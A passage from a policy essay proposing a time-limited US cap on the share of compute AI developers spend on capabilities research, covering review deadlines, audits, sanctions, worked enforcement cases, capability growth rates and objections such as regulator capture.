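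The hypothetical developer with 800,000 chips now uses 60% of its 10^28 FLOP a year for training and research. Under the cap it could use 2 × 10^27 FLOP, provided it found customers or safety research to use the rest of its chips.

| Day | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An interim limit of 40% starts | Developers gain less from a long review |
| 60 | Plans are due, and the default plan applies the next day to anyone without one | Developers already keep records of computing jobs, and nobody needs to judge whether a plan is missing |
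| 65 | The regulator finishes checking that plans are complete, and developers get five days to add missing parts | A forgotten signature should not cost a company its research |
| 90 | The regulator approves or rejects each plan, and the limit falls to 20% | There are perhaps ten plans to read, and rejection should not earn a developer a looser limit |
| 110 | Corrected plans are due | Further chances would turn into extensions |
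| 120 | The regulator rules on the corrections, and the default plan applies to anyone it rejects | The backstop needs no separate decision |
| 730 | The limit lapses unless Congress renews it | A figure chosen today will soon be out of date |

To give developers a reason to seek approval, the default plan allows only 10% for capabilities research and bans new training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a rule that inspectors can easily check. If the regulator misses a deadline, a complete plan takes effect provisionally, so that officials can't punish a company by leaving its plan unread.

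Developers report their totals every quarter, which gives auditors time to check them. The regulator assigns the auditors, who also see the job records every week because a quarterly report could arrive after a training run has finished. Dean and Larsen (2026) published a fuller version of the proposal under the same title. In that version, companies would publish their totals about every two weeks and would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not counted as capabilities research.

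Sanctions start small because honest mistakes in counting are likely. If a developer exceeds its allowance by up to 5%, it loses twice the excess from its next quarter's allowance. If it exceeds the allowance by more, it cannot add chips to its research clusters, a restriction that doesn't affect its customers. If it conceals a run, the regulator suspends all its training and research until its records are correct, and bars it from using or releasing the model so that it gains nothing from the run. When the limit lapses, the cap rises in monthly steps over half a year to avoid a sudden jump in research.

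### Five cases

A cooperative developer files on day 60 and gets approval on day 90. Suppose it mislabels some jobs and ends its first quarter at 20.5%. The quarterly report shows the overrun soon after day 180, and the next allowance falls to 19%. Smaller errors would remain. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer that reported 20% could be using 26%. The cap also doesn't restrict better algorithms, which let the developer achieve more with the same allowance.

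One developer files no plan by day 60, so the default plan applies from day 61. It files on day 100, and the regulator approves its plan on day 130. By then it has lost about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP of capabilities research. That much compute costs roughly $450 million at the chip prices used earlier, although the developer may have sold some of it to customers. The regulator can't enforce the deadline against companies it doesn't know about, so it would have to find them through chip sales and cloud records.

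The third developer's plan has every required section but says only that staff will classify jobs "appropriately". It passes the completeness check on day 65. The regulator rejects it on day 90, rejects an equally vague correction on day 120, and the default plan applies. By then the developer has lawfully used about 1.15 × 10^27 FLOP for capabilities research, slightly more than it took to train one of today's leading models. A more carefully written plan with a loophole might pass a 30-day review. Reviewers could reduce that risk by applying each developer's method to a random sample of its recent jobs and checking the results themselves.

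The fourth developer has an approved plan, but on day 91 it secretly starts a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as its whole quarterly allowance. The run needs 145,000 chips, or 18% of the developer's fleet, for 100 days. If the developer records the run as work for customers, who actually use 40% of the fleet, customer use appears to rise by 45% while customer payments stay the same. An auditor who compares the records with the first month's invoices could notice this around day 130, when the run is about two-fifths complete. The quarterly report would not arrive until after the run had ended.

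If the developer used rented chips that it never declared, the auditor would probably see nothing. Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the forms of evasion that worry them most. Whistleblowers and cloud records might still reveal the run, but nobody can say when. If the finished model had already helped to design its successor, a ban on using it would not undo that help.

In the last case the regulator does nothing. Its missed deadline is public on day 90, and the limit still falls to 20% because the drop requires no decision. But empty plans take effect along with good ones, and nobody acts on the auditors' findings. Congress could require auditors to publish their totals and let state attorneys general ask a court to enforce the cap. A court might take months, and a state would need access to the evidence. Until the court ruled, only honest developers would be sure to comply, and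 their competitors would gain on them.

### One doubling in 120 days

The regime is much faster than the laws for groundwater, air pollution and banks, but it may still be slow for AI. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, counted by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that the horizon at 80% success doubles every 4.2 months, or about 128 days. In the 120 days before the default plan replaces a rejected one, the horizon would grow by a factor of

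2^(120/128) ≈ 1.9.

During the three and a half years of California's groundwater procedure, it would double ten times and grow about a thousandfold.

The rate is uncertain. METR (2026) reports that its original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which would mean about 50% growth in 120 days. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, so this source of error has little effect on the comparison.

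Progress may have sped up since. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with great uncertainty. If time horizons sped up as much, they would double every two months instead of every four. But METR's estimate uses an index of easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement.

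Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do inside companies. He calculates from company data that models reach 80% success only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's data look more impressive at lower success rates. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length they could handle at those success rates at least doubled in seven months. This fits a doubling time of either four or six months. A legislature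 would be prudent to plan for one doubling during the review, even though the agents may remain unreliable.

A plan can therefore become outdated soon after approval. If agents start doing work that people did when the developer wrote the plan, the developer will need new ways to label the agents' jobs. The developer should update the plan with each quarterly report and keep using the old version until the regulator accepts the change.

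### Limits that do not wait for the review

The interim limit matters more than shortening the review by a few days. Without it, the developer could use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP for training and research in the first 120 days, as much as the cap allows in a year. The interim limit and the drop to 20% on day 90 reduce this to 1.15 × 10^27 FLOP. Congress could apply the 20% cap from day 0, but developers would then have to follow it before anyone had agreed how to count compute. Neither limit covers the months that Congress spends debating the bill, when developers could hurry to finish their largest runs.

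The 60 days for writing plans could also shrink if companies prepared earlier. AI Futures Project recommends choosing auditors and agreeing on their access before any limit exists. It also recommends testing the checks without enforcing a cap. By the time the statute took effect, companies would know most of what their plans had to contain.

A waiting period makes a slow review less dangerous. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a newly trained model helps build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait. A 30-day review would fit within that period but not within the 14 days that Anthropic now requires of itself. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine waiting periods with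 a compute cap, because the cap slows research immediately while the wait brings longer-term benefits.

Another way to save time is to write stricter limits into the statute in advance, to take effect when a measurement reaches a set threshold. IFP thinks such thresholds help politically because people who disagree about how fast AI will improve might still agree on what to do if it reaches a given point. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would not cross these limits until people could understand and monitor AI better. Perplexity is quick to calculate, but it may not reflect abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning. Pachocki did not propose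 an initial limit.

A trigger can come too late. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies reserve a quarter of their compute for safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, scores 169. The post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at almost everything at about 210. Five points used to correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so at a rate of one doubling every four months, the trigger would leave about 120 days. A regulator that only then began to collect and review plans would finish just as such a system arrived. ptd concedes that 25% at that point would be far too little and mainly wants to set a precedent.

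The measurements are also too rough for a precise trigger. ErnestScribbler finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every four months, a trigger could come about five months early or late, which is longer than the whole review. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of task length are not equally difficult for AI, since moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Long tasks are a particular problem because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more. In a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant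 to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A trigger therefore works better for tightening an existing limit than for starting one. AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

Fast reviews will produce mistakes. If the regulator rejects a good plan and doesn't correct the mistake until 30 days after day 120, the developer loses capabilities research worth about $100 million and could fall behind competitors. Approving a bad plan may be worse, because the mistake could stay hidden for months. The regulator should therefore be able to reopen an approval after the first audited quarter, when it has the developer's actual records. Developers would be less certain that their approval will last, but a longer initial review would still have to rely on their promises.

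### Objections to the whole design

The regulator could come to serve the companies it oversees, which is known as capture. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's cooperation, which makes the arrangement far less independent than bank examination. Four METR researchers worked there for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the information from other developers, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

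A statute could give auditors a right to enter and let companies keep secrets from the public but not from the regulator, but it would not create more experts. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves aren't evidence of bias, but a regulator would hire from the same small group, and its staff might hope to join a developer later.

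More government funding would help a little. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for testing AI. The hypothetical developer spends that much on training and research compute in about four days. The fixed percentages give officials less room to be lenient, but someone still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. A captured regulator would probably be lenient there, so auditors should publish the rules they use to classify jobs and the share of jobs in each category.

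A hostile regulator is the opposite danger. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could stop it. Under the invented regime, officials can't shut down a company's research by ignoring its plan, and a wrongful rejection halves the company's allowance but doesn't end its research. The statute should also require written reasons for each rejection and let a judge review a suspension within days.

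Officials could still send their toughest auditors to a company they disliked and overlook the same faults elsewhere. Assigning auditors at random would make this harder. Favouritism is easier to detect under a compute limit than under a limit on estimated risk. But companies are often only a few months ahead of one another, so even a brief wrongful suspension could change which one leads.

Le Pogam also argued that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. The cost of writing a plan is a weak example of this, because the regime covers only large developers. The percentage limit is a bigger problem, because it would let a well-funded newcomer without customers do very little capabilities research. Congress could let every developer use 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, worth about $250 million, before the limit applies. This would give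 newcomers some room while barely affecting the largest companies.

The cap favours cautious companies in one respect. A developer that already uses only a fifth of its compute for capabilities research doesn't have to cut back, while one that uses three-fifths has to cut back by two-thirds.

Critics could reasonably argue that Congress should skip developer plans and impose one cap and one method of counting on everyone, which would be simpler and give a captured or hostile regulator fewer decisions to distort. This argument is convincing for a pause or a cap on total compute, because individual plans would add little.

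The case for a uniform rule is less convincing for a cap on research. A uniform percentage is easy to state, but a company can evade it by calling research something else. Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every way of slowing AI benefits from verified disclosures of how companies use their compute, and a uniform cap would need them too. A regulator could write one method of counting research compute for all ten or so companies. But it would have to revise the method whenever their work changed, whereas plans let the companies propose the revisions.

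The best compromise is probably to write the default plan first, with a standard counting method, and apply it to every developer from day 0 at the interim limit. A developer that wanted a different method would have to show that its method was at least as easy to audit. Most might never try, and the regulator could then spend its time on the job records.
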